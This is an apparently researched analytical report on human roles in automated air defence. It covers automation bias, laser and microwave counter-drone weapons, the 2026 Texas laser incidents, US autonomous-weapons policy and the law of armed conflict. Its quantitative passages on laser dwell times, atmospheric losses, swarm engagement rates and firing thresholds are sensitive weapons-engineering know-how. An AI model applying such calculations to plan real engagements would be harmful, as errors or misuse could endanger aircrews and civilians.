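In the same experiment, Skitka found that students working with **a second person** made about as many errors as students working alone. Overall, students followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If two people checked independently and either could stop a wrong action, that should fall to about 29 per cent (0.54 × 0.54). Pairs did not do that well, perhaps because each person left the checking to the other. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone.

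Skitka's co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and nobody had told them to look for reasons to disagree. A person whose only job is to object might do better, but these experiments did not test that. The objection also has to reach someone who will act on it, which did not happen on the *Vincennes*.

Making people feel responsible has also had mixed results. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight simulation in which holding people responsible for their accuracy reduced automation bias. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful people, in which case a commander cannot produce the same result by issuing an order.

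Better displays can help if they provide evidence instead of a reminder. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction made no difference to Skitka's students. The explanations in the Israeli experiment made people more willing to accept the aid's advice, which is an improvement only when the advice is right. A display that showed how uncertain a track was might encourage operators to doubt it when they should, and the case for such a display is reasonable but mostly untested in air defence. However, a busy person can take in only so much, and *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* identifies the conflict between rich information and a manageable screen as a central problem for counter-drone crews.

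After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the U.S. Navy funded research into decision-making under stress, and its designers later looked for ways to reduce the load on ships' crews. One approach was to organise the screen around tasks instead of raw data. Cowen and Williams describe a ship-defence display, developed by Glenn Osga and colleagues at a Navy laboratory, that showed completed, current and upcoming tasks as icons. Operators had less searching and filtering to do and could pay more attention to the wider situation. Such a display might have given somebody on the *Vincennes* time to check an altitude, though that would also have depended on the software listing the right tasks.

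**Fewer alerts** would also take up less of operators' attention. Take the earlier classifier, which finds 45 of 50 hostile tracks among 1,000 and raises 48 false alarms. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 40 but cuts the false alarms to about 10. Four in five alerts are now genuine instead of about half, so operators have better reason to take each one seriously. But the system now misses 10 hostile tracks instead of five, and Skitka's students were bad at noticing what their aid had not announced. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that research on automated aids has found that false alarms and misses affect people's reliance differently. A designer therefore can't judge the stricter setting by the total number of errors alone.

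**Automation that people can set to intermediate levels** would address Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Cowen and Williams propose that, unless there is almost no time, operators should approve actions rather than veto them. They also want the system to warn people while it is still coping with a fault, before it fails suddenly. If a battery paused only for tracks with weak evidence, such as those that only one radar reports, the operator would examine a few doubtful tracks instead of hundreds of ordinary ones.

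The idea is attractive because it directs human attention to the cases where the computer has least evidence. It would not catch an error when the computer's evidence appears sound, such as a track that two misaligned radars both report. It would also give the crew more settings to keep in mind. Patriot had only a handful of modes in 2003, yet the tactical director either did not know or did not remember which one the batteries were in.

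## How do lasers and microwave weapons change the decision?

A directed-energy weapon damages its target with a laser beam or microwaves instead of a projectile. A missile crew can often do little after launch, but a laser beam must stay on the target for several seconds and ends as soon as someone switches it off, so a laser crew also decides when to stop. A microwave weapon can disable many drones at once, so its crew has to decide whether to fire into a volume of air instead of at a single track.

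### How long the beam has to stay on the target

A laser engagement starts with a track, which tells a turret where to point its telescope. A camera looking through the telescope finds the object, and software holds the beam on one part of it until that part fails. Ryan (2026), in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, describes LOCUST, a laser that the U.S. Army uses against drones, as aiming at components of the aircraft in this way. The light covers 5 km in about 17 millionths of a second, so the laser does not have to aim ahead of a moving target. It does have to stay on the target for a dwell time of

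*t* = *E* × *A* / (*P* × *τ*)

Here *E* is the energy per square centimetre that disables the target, *A* is the area of the spot, *P* is the laser's power and *τ* is the share of the light that gets through the air.

If a 70 kW laser makes a spot 10 cm across on a rocket 5 km away, the spot covers 78.5 square centimetres, and in perfectly clear air each square centimetre receives about 0.9 kW. If the casing fails at 5 kJ per square centimetre, the beam must stay on it for 5.6 seconds. Moving the beam to the next rocket might take another 1.5 seconds, which makes 7.1 seconds per rocket. If a group of rockets stays within reach for 25 seconds, the laser can stop three of them.

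The 5 kJ is a round assumption. A spinning rocket spreads the heat around its casing and takes longer to fail, while a plastic drone may need much less. Some of the other numbers have published counterparts. Iron Beam, Israel's laser against rockets and drones, is in the 100 kW class, and SOFX gives the power of the AMP-HEL, the Army's version of LOCUST, as 20 kW. The table keeps the same spot and the same 5 kJ:

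| Laser and air | Dwell time | Rockets stopped in 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW, clear air | 3.9 seconds | 4 |
| 70 kW, clear air | 5.6 seconds | 3 |
| 70 kW, haze that removes 10 per cent of the light per kilometre | 9.5 seconds | 2 |
| 70 kW, haze that removes 30 per cent per kilometre | 33 seconds | 0 |
| 20 kW, clear air | 19.6 seconds | 1 |

The AMP-HEL does badly here because it is meant to shoot down small drones, not rockets. The two rows with haze matter more for the crew's decision. Haze can make a laser that was useful in the morning useless by the afternoon, and thick cloud can stop the beam altogether, so whoever relies on the laser has to know whether it will work before the attack starts.

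Dwell time depends even more on the size of the spot than on the laser's power, because the spot's area grows with the square of its diameter. According to press reports, earlier designs of Iron Beam could put 100 kW on a coin-sized spot 10 km away. For a spot 3 cm across, the dwell time would be about a third of a second. But turbulence and vibration enlarge the spot, and even a perfect beam spreads with distance, so a rocket twice as far away needs roughly four times the dwell time.

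Heat limits how long the laser can keep firing. In Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*, the expert Kalisky says that such a laser turns only 30 per cent of its energy into light. At that efficiency, a 70 kW beam would produce about 163 kW of heat. TWZ's *Israel's Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones* explains that a laser can fire only a limited number of shots in a row before it has to cool down. Kalisky also points out that each laser deals with one target at a time, so stopping a swarm takes many lasers working together. Two of the 70 kW lasers could stop six rockets, but only if they are kept from targeting the same ones.

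Schmidt and Pronk group directed energy with guns and nets as weapons that need a line of sight. A ship therefore can't use a laser against a target that only another ship's radar is tracking, as *Anzio* did with a missile in 1994. A laser's limited range also restricts the time available to destroy a target. If the laser is effective out to 5 km, the example ship's 900 m/s missile covers that distance in 5.6 seconds, so the beam would burn through at about the moment of impact. Against the 300 m/s missile, the ship would have almost 17 seconds, enough to burn through two.

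### Does approval slow the laser down?

If an operator needs 3 seconds to approve each rocket and the 70 kW laser cannot fire until the approval comes, each rocket takes 10.1 seconds and the laser stops two in 25 seconds instead of three. If the operator approves the next rocket while the beam is still on the current one, only the first approval adds a delay. The laser then stops the third rocket after 24.3 seconds, just inside the 25-second window. But the operator has to judge a new target while watching the current one for a reason to stop firing.

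Working in parallel helps only while the laser is slower than the person. With the coin-sized spot, a 100 kW laser needs less than 2 seconds per rocket, including the time to move the beam. It could stop 13 rockets in 25 seconds without approvals, but only seven if one operator needs 3 seconds to approve each shot. Human approval barely reduces the number of rockets today's lasers can stop, partly because the lasers are slow. The pressure to remove human approval will probably grow as they improve.

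Drones leave more time for human approval. In the earlier example, a radar detects 50 drones at 15 km, flying at 50 m/s. They take 200 seconds to come within 5 km of the laser and another 100 to arrive. At 7.1 seconds each, the 70 kW laser can destroy 14 before they arrive. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each drone will have approved ten before the first comes within reach, and can approve the other four while the laser fires at those already approved. Careful human approval therefore doesn't reduce the number destroyed, though 36 drones still get through unless another weapon stops them. If the drones are flimsy enough to fail after 2 seconds, the laser could destroy 28, but the operator would again be the limit, because only 14 could be approved in time.

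The laser's short reach has a similar effect at sea. A 900 m/s missile takes about 25 seconds to fly from the example ship's horizon to a point 5 km from the ship. The crew can use that time to check what the object is, because the laser can't reach it yet. A ship that also carries interceptors has less freedom to wait, because each second of delay brings the interception closer to the ship.

### Microwaves and everything in the beam

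A high-power microwave weapon sends out short, intense pulses of radio energy. The pulses drive currents through a drone's wiring that make its electronics reset or burn out. The beam passes through cloud and dust much better than a laser does, and it needs far less precise aim because it spreads into a cone. A cone 10 degrees wide is about 175 m across at 1 km.

Most published results come from demonstrations. The American company Epirus reported in August 2025 that its Leonidas weapon had disabled 49 drones at once. In April 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence announced that RapidDestroyer, a British weapon with a range of up to 1 km, had stopped two swarms in a trial in Wales. A drone flying at 50 m/s covers that kilometre in 20 seconds. An operator can't examine 49 drones in that time, but doesn't need to, because one decision covers them all.

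But a microwave operator cannot spare individual drones within the cone. If each of 20 drones there has a 2 per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 33 per cent. With 50 drones, it is 64 per cent. A laser crew that recognises a friendly drone can skip it and shoot at the next, but a microwave crew has to decide whether stopping the whole group is worth losing the friendly drone. If that drone is cheap, it may well be. The answer changes if a helicopter is behind the swarm, because the pulse might also disturb its electronics.

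Approving a microwave shot is therefore more like closing a block of airspace than selecting a target. Someone has to make sure that the cone contains no friendly aircraft and no radio or radar that the defence needs. This is largely a matter of planning, and with 20 seconds of warning, most of it has to happen before the drones appear. The result is also harder to judge than a missile's. A drone with dead electronics may drop at once or glide on for some distance, and one whose electronics have only reset may recover.

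### Who chooses between beam and missile?

Lasers are attractive because each shot is cheap. In DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test* (2026), Wahid Nawabi, head of the company that makes the LOCUST laser, compares a Patriot missile at about $4 million with a laser shot at about $3. His comparison leaves out the cost of the laser itself, and the two weapons are rarely options for the same target. Even so, defenders who have both will want to use the laser wherever they can.

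JNS reports that Daniel Gold, who heads Israel's defence research directorate, described lasers as a complement to Iron Dome, not a replacement. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that Israel tested Iron Dome and the Iron Beam laser together in mid-2026, with large swarms in mind. Public sources do not make clear whether a person or the software makes the final choice between them. Iron Beam's developers have integrated it into Iron Dome, whose software already proposes interceptions to an operator, so laser shots will most likely appear as proposals on the same screen. On American destroyers, the HELIOS laser connects to the Aegis combat system, so a captain could in principle write rules for it as for a missile.

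The choice between laser and missile depends on a rocket's place in the queue as well as on cost. In the example with 25 seconds, suppose a missile needs 8 seconds to reach the rockets and the crew needs 2 seconds to see that the laser has failed. There is then time for a missile only if the laser finishes with a rocket by the 15th second. The 70 kW laser finishes with the first rocket after 7.1 seconds and the second after 14.2, so both have a missile as backup. It would finish with the third after 21.3 seconds, which is too late. The defence must either send a missile at the third rocket before knowing whether the laser will work, or rely on the laser alone. An operator who approves "laser" for all three accepts a larger risk for the third, and may not realise it unless the display shows when it becomes too late to launch a missile.

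### What the weapons have done so far

Israel has the longest combat record with lasers, but that record comes from a smaller system than Iron Beam. JNS reports that the smaller laser made more than 40 interceptions during the war with Hezbollah that ended in November 2024. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025) dates Iron Beam's delivery to 28 December 2025.

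Calling Iron Beam "operational" overstated its readiness. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Ynetnews' *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel's Iron Beam* described footage of an apparent drone interception, which the military did not confirm. On 12 March, the Israeli military said it was not using the laser regularly. The air force later said it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference, according to The Jerusalem Post. In August, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reported that the system was still not operational. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reports plans for a bigger role by the end of 2026. According to CTech, Israel has withheld interception rates and methods during the war, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the laser succeeds.

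Ukraine may have used a laser against a faster target, a jet-powered Russian drone. *A Breakthrough for Air Defense*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, relays a report from an adviser to Ukraine's president that a Ukrainian-made laser shot one down for the first time. One interception would show that it is possible, but we can't judge the laser's reliability without knowing the number of attempts.

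Most recorded uses of laser weapons at sea have been tests. The destroyer *Preble* fired HELIOS, a laser of at least 60 kW, at a drone during a trial in the 2024 financial year. The British laser DragonFire has hit drones on a test range in Scotland, and the Royal Navy expects to have it on a destroyer in 2027. The U.S. Army first sent the LOCUST laser overseas in 2022, according to Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth*, but the weapon's best-documented shots were in Texas.

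### What lies behind the target

A laser beam that misses its target, or burns through it, keeps going, whereas a missile that misses usually destroys itself or falls within a few kilometres. A laser crew therefore has to know what is behind the target as well as what the target is.

A laser beam can endanger a pilot's eyes at distances where it probably couldn't burn through the aircraft's skin. If the 70 kW beam leaves a mirror 45 cm wide, the size in the latest Iron Beam, and focuses on a drone 5 km away, it will be about 1.35 m wide at 20 km, ignoring losses in the air. There it would be some 180 times weaker than on the drone, probably too weak to burn through an airliner's skin, but it would still carry almost 5 watts per square centimetre. A common eye-safety limit at this wavelength is about 0.005 watts per square centimetre for exposures of ten seconds or more, so a pilot looking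 into the beam would receive nearly a thousand times the limit.

At 500 km, the height of many satellites, the same beam is about 45 m wide and around 3 per cent as strong as sunlight. It would not heat a satellite noticeably, but a satellite's telescope could focus it onto a sensitive detector. The American military's Laser Clearinghouse compares planned laser firings with satellite orbits and tells crews when and where they must not fire. Crews need this information in advance because a satellite passing overhead at that height moves almost 5 degrees across the sky during a 5.6-second dwell, and no operator could avoid it by eye. A commander must also decide beforehand whether the crew may fire anyway when a rocket is about to land on the base.

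To avoid hitting aircraft, crews can use fixed no-fire sectors, agreements with air traffic control and automatic cut-offs. In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American civil airspace, tested the cut-off on the AMP-HEL laser at White Sands in New Mexico. DefenseScoop reports that testers flew aircraft behind simulated targets, and that the laser did not fire when it detected ADS-B, the signal airliners use to broadcast their position. At one point the laser shut down for no apparent reason while tracking a target without firing. The testers found that an airliner bound for Albuquerque, far beyond the laser's range, had entered the one-degree angle around the laser's line of aim.

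Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said of the laser that "you almost have to force it to fire". Air-defence systems usually recommend a shot that a person may veto, but here the machine can block a shot that a person wants to take. This is a good use of automation, because a computer can watch the whole line of fire continuously, and wrongly blocking a shot at a small drone usually does little harm.

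But the cut-off can fail much as IFF does. An aircraft with a broken transmitter sends no signal, and neither do some military flights. McLellan said the system also blocked shots in tests with "unknown" aircraft, so it may use other evidence, but the task force has not published the results. An enemy could also have a drone broadcast an airliner's signal so that the cut-off stops the laser from firing at it.

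In the same test, the team fired at a Boeing 767 fuselage on the ground for up to 8 seconds at the laser's "maximum effective range" and reported no structural damage. This is reassuring for an aircraft far behind a drone, but it is weaker evidence for one between the laser and the drone, where the beam could be several times as strong. Firing at a fuselage without pilots also doesn't directly show how the beam would affect them, though Army Technology reports that the test informed an analysis of aircrew eye safety. When an interviewer asked Nawabi whether the laser could bring down an airliner, he replied that "the system is designed to not make mistakes like that". He was referring to the cut-off and did not say what the beam would do if it hit an airliner.

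### El Paso and Fort Hancock, February 2026

The White Sands test was a response to two incidents in Texas. In January the Pentagon lent a LOCUST laser to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the American border agency. In early February CBP fired it near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso. Bloomberg Government's *El Paso Shutdown Puts Focus on Army's Struggle to Counter Drones* (2026) reports that the laser was across the state line in New Mexico.

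Late on 10 February, a few days after the shot, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, then lifted it within hours. NPR (2026) reports that the Pentagon had permitted CBP to use the laser. According to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*, medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, and neither El Paso nor its air traffic controllers had expected the closure.

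Accounts still differ on what the laser hit. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it was a cartel drone. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) cites a source who said it was a balloon, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that officials later identified it as Mylar balloons. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone* (2026) reports that the shot hit no target. The balloon account has the most support, but no official inquiry has published findings.

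The agencies also disagree on whether CBP and the Pentagon needed the FAA's consent. Senator Duckworth's office (2026) published a letter that sets out both positions. The FAA said that the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment, so it had to close the airspace. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that coordination had gone on for 14 months and that the law did not require FAA approval. Duckworth replied that the same law requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk together before anyone fires. Both readings of the law could be correct, since a duty to assess the risk together need not give the FAA a right to forbid the shot. The FAA apparently had no way to stop the laser, so it closed the airspace to keep aircraft away.

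About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, 50 miles from El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. Flying cites a preliminary Pentagon report that CBP had not told the military it was flying there, so the soldiers treated the drone as unknown. In a joint statement, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening". The FAA then restricted flights below 18,000 feet over a small area around the town.

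This was a familiar kind of friendly fire and had little to do with the weapon being a laser. A camera can show that an object is a drone but not whose it is, and the soldiers had no flight plan to check it against. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that agency leaders had acknowledged, at a classified briefing, that there had been serious failures. She also thought that the lack of coordination before the El Paso shot had probably broken the law.

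On 10 April the FAA and the Pentagon signed an agreement. The FAA (2026) announced that the lasers pose no "undue risk" to passenger aircraft, while its administrator, Bryan Bedford, made the stronger claim that they present no "increased risk". The agencies have not released the text. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement allows pre-approved use of counter-drone weapons under defined conditions, which should reduce the need for emergency closures. This means officials give part of the authorisation months in advance instead of at the moment of firing. Pre-approval would have helped at El Paso, where the dispute was about airspace, but it would have saved the drone at Fort Hancock only if the conditions included a check on who else was flying.

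The lasers went back into use in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 August and destroyed 11 drones in ten days. Military officials said in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* that suspected drone flights had fallen by about three quarters. Officials acknowledged that smugglers might have changed their routes, according to Ryan. The figures also do not include how many times the lasers fired without success, or how many harmless objects the crews considered but did not fire at. *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman, 2026) reports plans to use lasers against drones around the rocket launch pads in Florida.

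### The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers

One treaty deals specifically with laser weapons, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It took effect in 1998, and the United States joined in 2009. The protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses.

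The protocol's ban on blinding lasers doesn't cover a laser designed to burn through drones, even though it could blind someone. The protocol expressly exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. The mention of optical equipment matters for HELIOS, which has a weaker beam for dazzling drones' cameras as well as one that burns drones. The definition of a blinding laser also doesn't cover injury to a person looking through binoculars, although binoculars make the injury worse by collecting more light.

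The protocol does require states to take "all feasible precautions", including training and other practical measures, to avoid permanently blinding people. This duty applies to every shot, but it doesn't require a person to approve each one, so an automatic cut-off could count as a precaution just as an operator's check could. What is feasible also depends on the time available. A crew at the Texas border can wait for a small aircraft to leave the line of fire, but a crew with a rocket overhead may not have time to.

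Most of the danger comes from the direct beam. If a drone's surface scatters 10 per cent of a 70 kW beam evenly, the reflected light falls below the eye-safety limit about 7 m from the drone. A flat, shiny surface is worse because it can send a narrow reflection much farther, in an unintended direction. No-fire sectors drawn around the line of aim do not cover such reflections.

### Do cheap shots make crews fire too soon?

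The earlier threshold for firing left out the price of the shot. If *C* is that price, in the same units as the two harms, firing is the lesser evil when

*p* > (*W* + *C*) / (*W* + *M*).

Suppose an unknown drone could do $1 million of damage, and shooting down a friendly drone by mistake would cost $200,000. The crew should fire a $100,000 interceptor if the probability that the drone is hostile exceeds 25 per cent. The threshold falls to about 17 per cent for a $3 laser shot. For a $4 million missile it exceeds 100 per cent, so the crew should never fire one at this drone. If the drone has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile, the crew should fire only the laser.

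The price of a shot hardly matters when there are people aboard the target. If a wrongful shot is 100 times as bad as a missed threat, and the interceptor costs a tenth as much as a missed threat, the threshold for firing is 99.1 per cent with the interceptor and 99.0 per cent with the laser. Cheaper shots should therefore lead to more mistakes with small unmanned objects but leave the rules for airliners largely unchanged. The two Texas incidents, with what were probably balloons and a friendly drone, fit this pattern. It seems very unlikely that anyone would fire a Patriot missile at a party balloon, but two cases prove very little.

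If a shot really costs less, it makes sense to lower the threshold and fire on weaker evidence, and a defence that hesitates to fire missiles at cheap drones will let some through. But *W* includes more than the object. At El Paso the laser shot led to the closure of an airport, and a city councillor estimated that a full ten-day closure could have cost the city $40 million to $50 million or more. A crew that thinks of the shot as costing $3 will leave such losses out of its calculation.

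A crew that learns of its mistake while firing can switch the beam off, which should make early firing safer. If half of all wrongful shots ended that way without damage, *W* would in effect be halved and the threshold in the example would fall to 9 per cent, but half seems far too optimistic. Suppose a correction, such as a call from the drone's owner, takes one minute to arrive on average and is equally likely to come at any moment. The chance that it comes during a 5.6-second dwell is about 9 per cent, or about 5 per cent if it must come in the first half of the dwell, before the damage is permanent. A crew that waits a minute before firing has a 63 per cent chance of receiving the correction in time.

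The better argument for the laser's safety is that it lets the crew fire later. The example ship's interceptor takes 12.5 seconds to reach a target 10 km away. The 70 kW laser needs 5.6 seconds for a target 5 km away and less for a closer one, so the longer the crew waits as a slow drone approaches, the less time the laser needs. A crew with one suspicious drone in view can keep the camera on it, call the neighbouring units and still have time to fire. It can't do this with 50 drones in view, because more of them get through while the laser is idle.

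Crews may also overestimate their ability to switch the weapon off in time. If they fire on weaker evidence because they expect to be able to stop, but in practice stop only one wrongful shot in 20, they will destroy more friendly drones than before. The automatic cut-off at White Sands is a more convincing safeguard because it reacts without waiting for anyone to order a stop. It protects aircraft that broadcast their position, so commanders could extend this protection to friendly drones by fitting them with a coded transmitter and programming the laser to recognise it.

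## What do law and policy require of the human role?

No treaty requires a person to approve each air-defence shot. American policy doesn't either, although some officers who work under it have believed that it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that a human had to be "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, replied that he was "simply wrong".

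### The American directive

The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, calls it the first major update since then.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and fire at them with nothing more from an operator. Systems whose shots an operator can veto count as autonomous too. The definition doesn't depend on artificial intelligence, so it covers a Phalanx gun running on fixed rules but not a language model that only advises a crew. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That refusal doesn't affect the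 guns and missiles that have been able to fire by themselves for decades.

A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. These groups include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A captain who sets Aegis to fire at anything that matches a rule is therefore using it as an autonomous weapon, even if the crew wrote the rule carefully.

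Software in a semi-autonomous system may find, identify and rank targets and time the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to engage. An operator who approves whatever is at the top of the list would seem to meet that condition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The proposal is sensible for air defence, because the computer that labelled the British Tornado a missile made the important mistake before anyone was asked to approve a shot.

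Designers of both kinds of system must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whether a commander or an operator supplies it. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Because it mentions commanders as well as operators, a decision made hours before the attack can count. Some of the other requirements are more specific:

- The system must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
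- The display must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
- Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The tactical director who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003, without knowing that one would fire, could have used a display like that.

The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. It expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive gives no number, so somebody has to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

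A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check, among other things, the testing plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the design leaves room for human judgement. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Lawfare points out that the directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, and does not ban or permit any particular type.

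In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Many of the autonomous weapons the United States already had were air defences, and most of those are exempt, which would explain the lack of reviews more simply than waivers would.

### A ship's gun, a Patriot battery and a city

The main exemption covers operator-supervised systems that engage materiel, meaning equipment and not people, in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The system must be protecting an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with people aboard. The table applies these conditions to three defences firing in automatic mode:

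| Condition | Phalanx on a destroyer | Patriot at an airbase | Rocket defence of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator supervises | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Yes, if someone can stop it |
| The targets are materiel | Yes, for missiles | Yes for missiles, arguable for crewed aircraft | Yes |
| The defence is local | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Yes for ballistic missiles, often not for aircraft | Yes |
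| It protects an installation or a crewed platform | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

An operator-supervised system is one designed so that people can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The ship's gun, Phalanx, fits this definition best, but even its operator has little time to intervene. It fires about 75 rounds a second, so an operator who needs 1.5 seconds to react will stop it after another 110 or so. Those extra rounds do no harm if the target is a missile, but if it is a helicopter, the damage is probably done by then. The definition concerns what the system was designed to allow, so a working off switch may satisfy it even when nobody could use the switch in time.

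The exemption covers Patriot when it defends the airbase against an incoming ballistic missile, even if the battery is elsewhere, because networked defence is included. It less clearly covers fire at an aircraft 100 km away, which would take almost seven minutes to arrive and is hardly a time-critical threat. The text arguably allows automatic fire even at a crewed aircraft, because the Pentagon's dictionary has counted aircraft as materiel. The 2012 version expressly excluded "selecting humans as targets", but that might not have protected the pilot, because the target would have been the aircraft.

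The directive doesn't bind Israel, so Iron Dome is only a model for the third case. If an operator approved each interception, an American equivalent would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. If it fired by itself, the exemption would apply only if the Pentagon treated a city as an "installation with personnel", which stretches the meaning of the phrase. A shield over the whole country would raise the same difficulty. Senior officials could still approve either system, so the directive would at most delay one they wanted.

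These limits also bind commanders in the field, who need the same senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside the exempt uses. Leaving a Patriot battery in automatic mode against every kind of aircraft through a quiet night could break this rule, even if nobody had modified the system.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

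The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it doesn't repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition fits a human veto better than human approval. The new wording might change very little for an exempt system like Phalanx, but it could lower the standard for weapons that now need senior review.

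Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident, and that the host country might then restrict American bases or overflights. His letter praised the existing directive for procedures that confine weapons to a defined area and let people stop them, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported.

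Congress may write part of the policy into law. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. This monitoring duty is stricter than any the directive places on operators, though older air defences with fixed rules may not count as AI-enabled. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it is uncertain whether the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons in the annual defence bill will become law, and that the House version is less specific.

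### An unidentified track under the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to defenders too. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

**Distinction** means that a force may attack only military objectives. A missile flying towards a base is clearly a military objective. For a silent aircraft, the law sets no minimum probability that it is hostile, but it requires more than a comparison of harms. In the earlier example, the formula could still support firing when only 34 per cent of silent aircraft were hostile. A commander who knew only that percentage would struggle to show that the aircraft was a military objective, however much damage an attacker could do. The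 protocol also contains a presumption that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian if there is doubt, and the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar one since 2023. Lawyers can still dispute whether an unidentified radar contact counts as such an object.

Weapons free, which allows fire at unidentified aircraft, is therefore hard to justify where airliners fly. It is much easier to justify over a battlefield with closed airspace, because an unidentified aircraft there is very unlikely to be civilian. Rules of engagement, rather than the principle of distinction, protect a force's own jets, so a friendly-fire shootdown can break every order in force without being a war crime.

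The duty to take **precautions** applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances. A crew with 46 seconds can recheck the IFF reply and the flight path, while a crew with seven can check almost nothing. Neither is legally required to make checks it has no time for.

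But the officer who chose the automatic mode, wrote the firing rule or loaded the IFF codes had hours or months to take precautions. Most of the feasible precautions in the friendly-fire cases could have been taken then: loading the missing codes in Kuwait, repairing the *Gettysburg*'s interrogator and aligning the launcher near Tehran. States must also protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations as far as they can. Closing the airport in Tehran in 2020 would have protected the airliner without anyone having to identify it.

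**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. When a defender intercepts a rocket, the harm to civilians comes mostly from falling debris. If the rocket would land in an empty field but the debris would fall on a suburb, intercepting it gains nothing and endangers people. Iron Dome leaves rockets headed for empty ground alone to save interceptors, and proportionality supports the same decision. If the rocket is heading for the suburb, some risk from debris is easy to justify.

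Civil aircraft have additional protection in peacetime. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, governments added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, without affecting their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. The convention does not limit states' freedom of action in war, but an airliner is then still a civilian object under the rules above. Failure to answer the radio is a reason for suspicion but does not make an airliner a lawful target.

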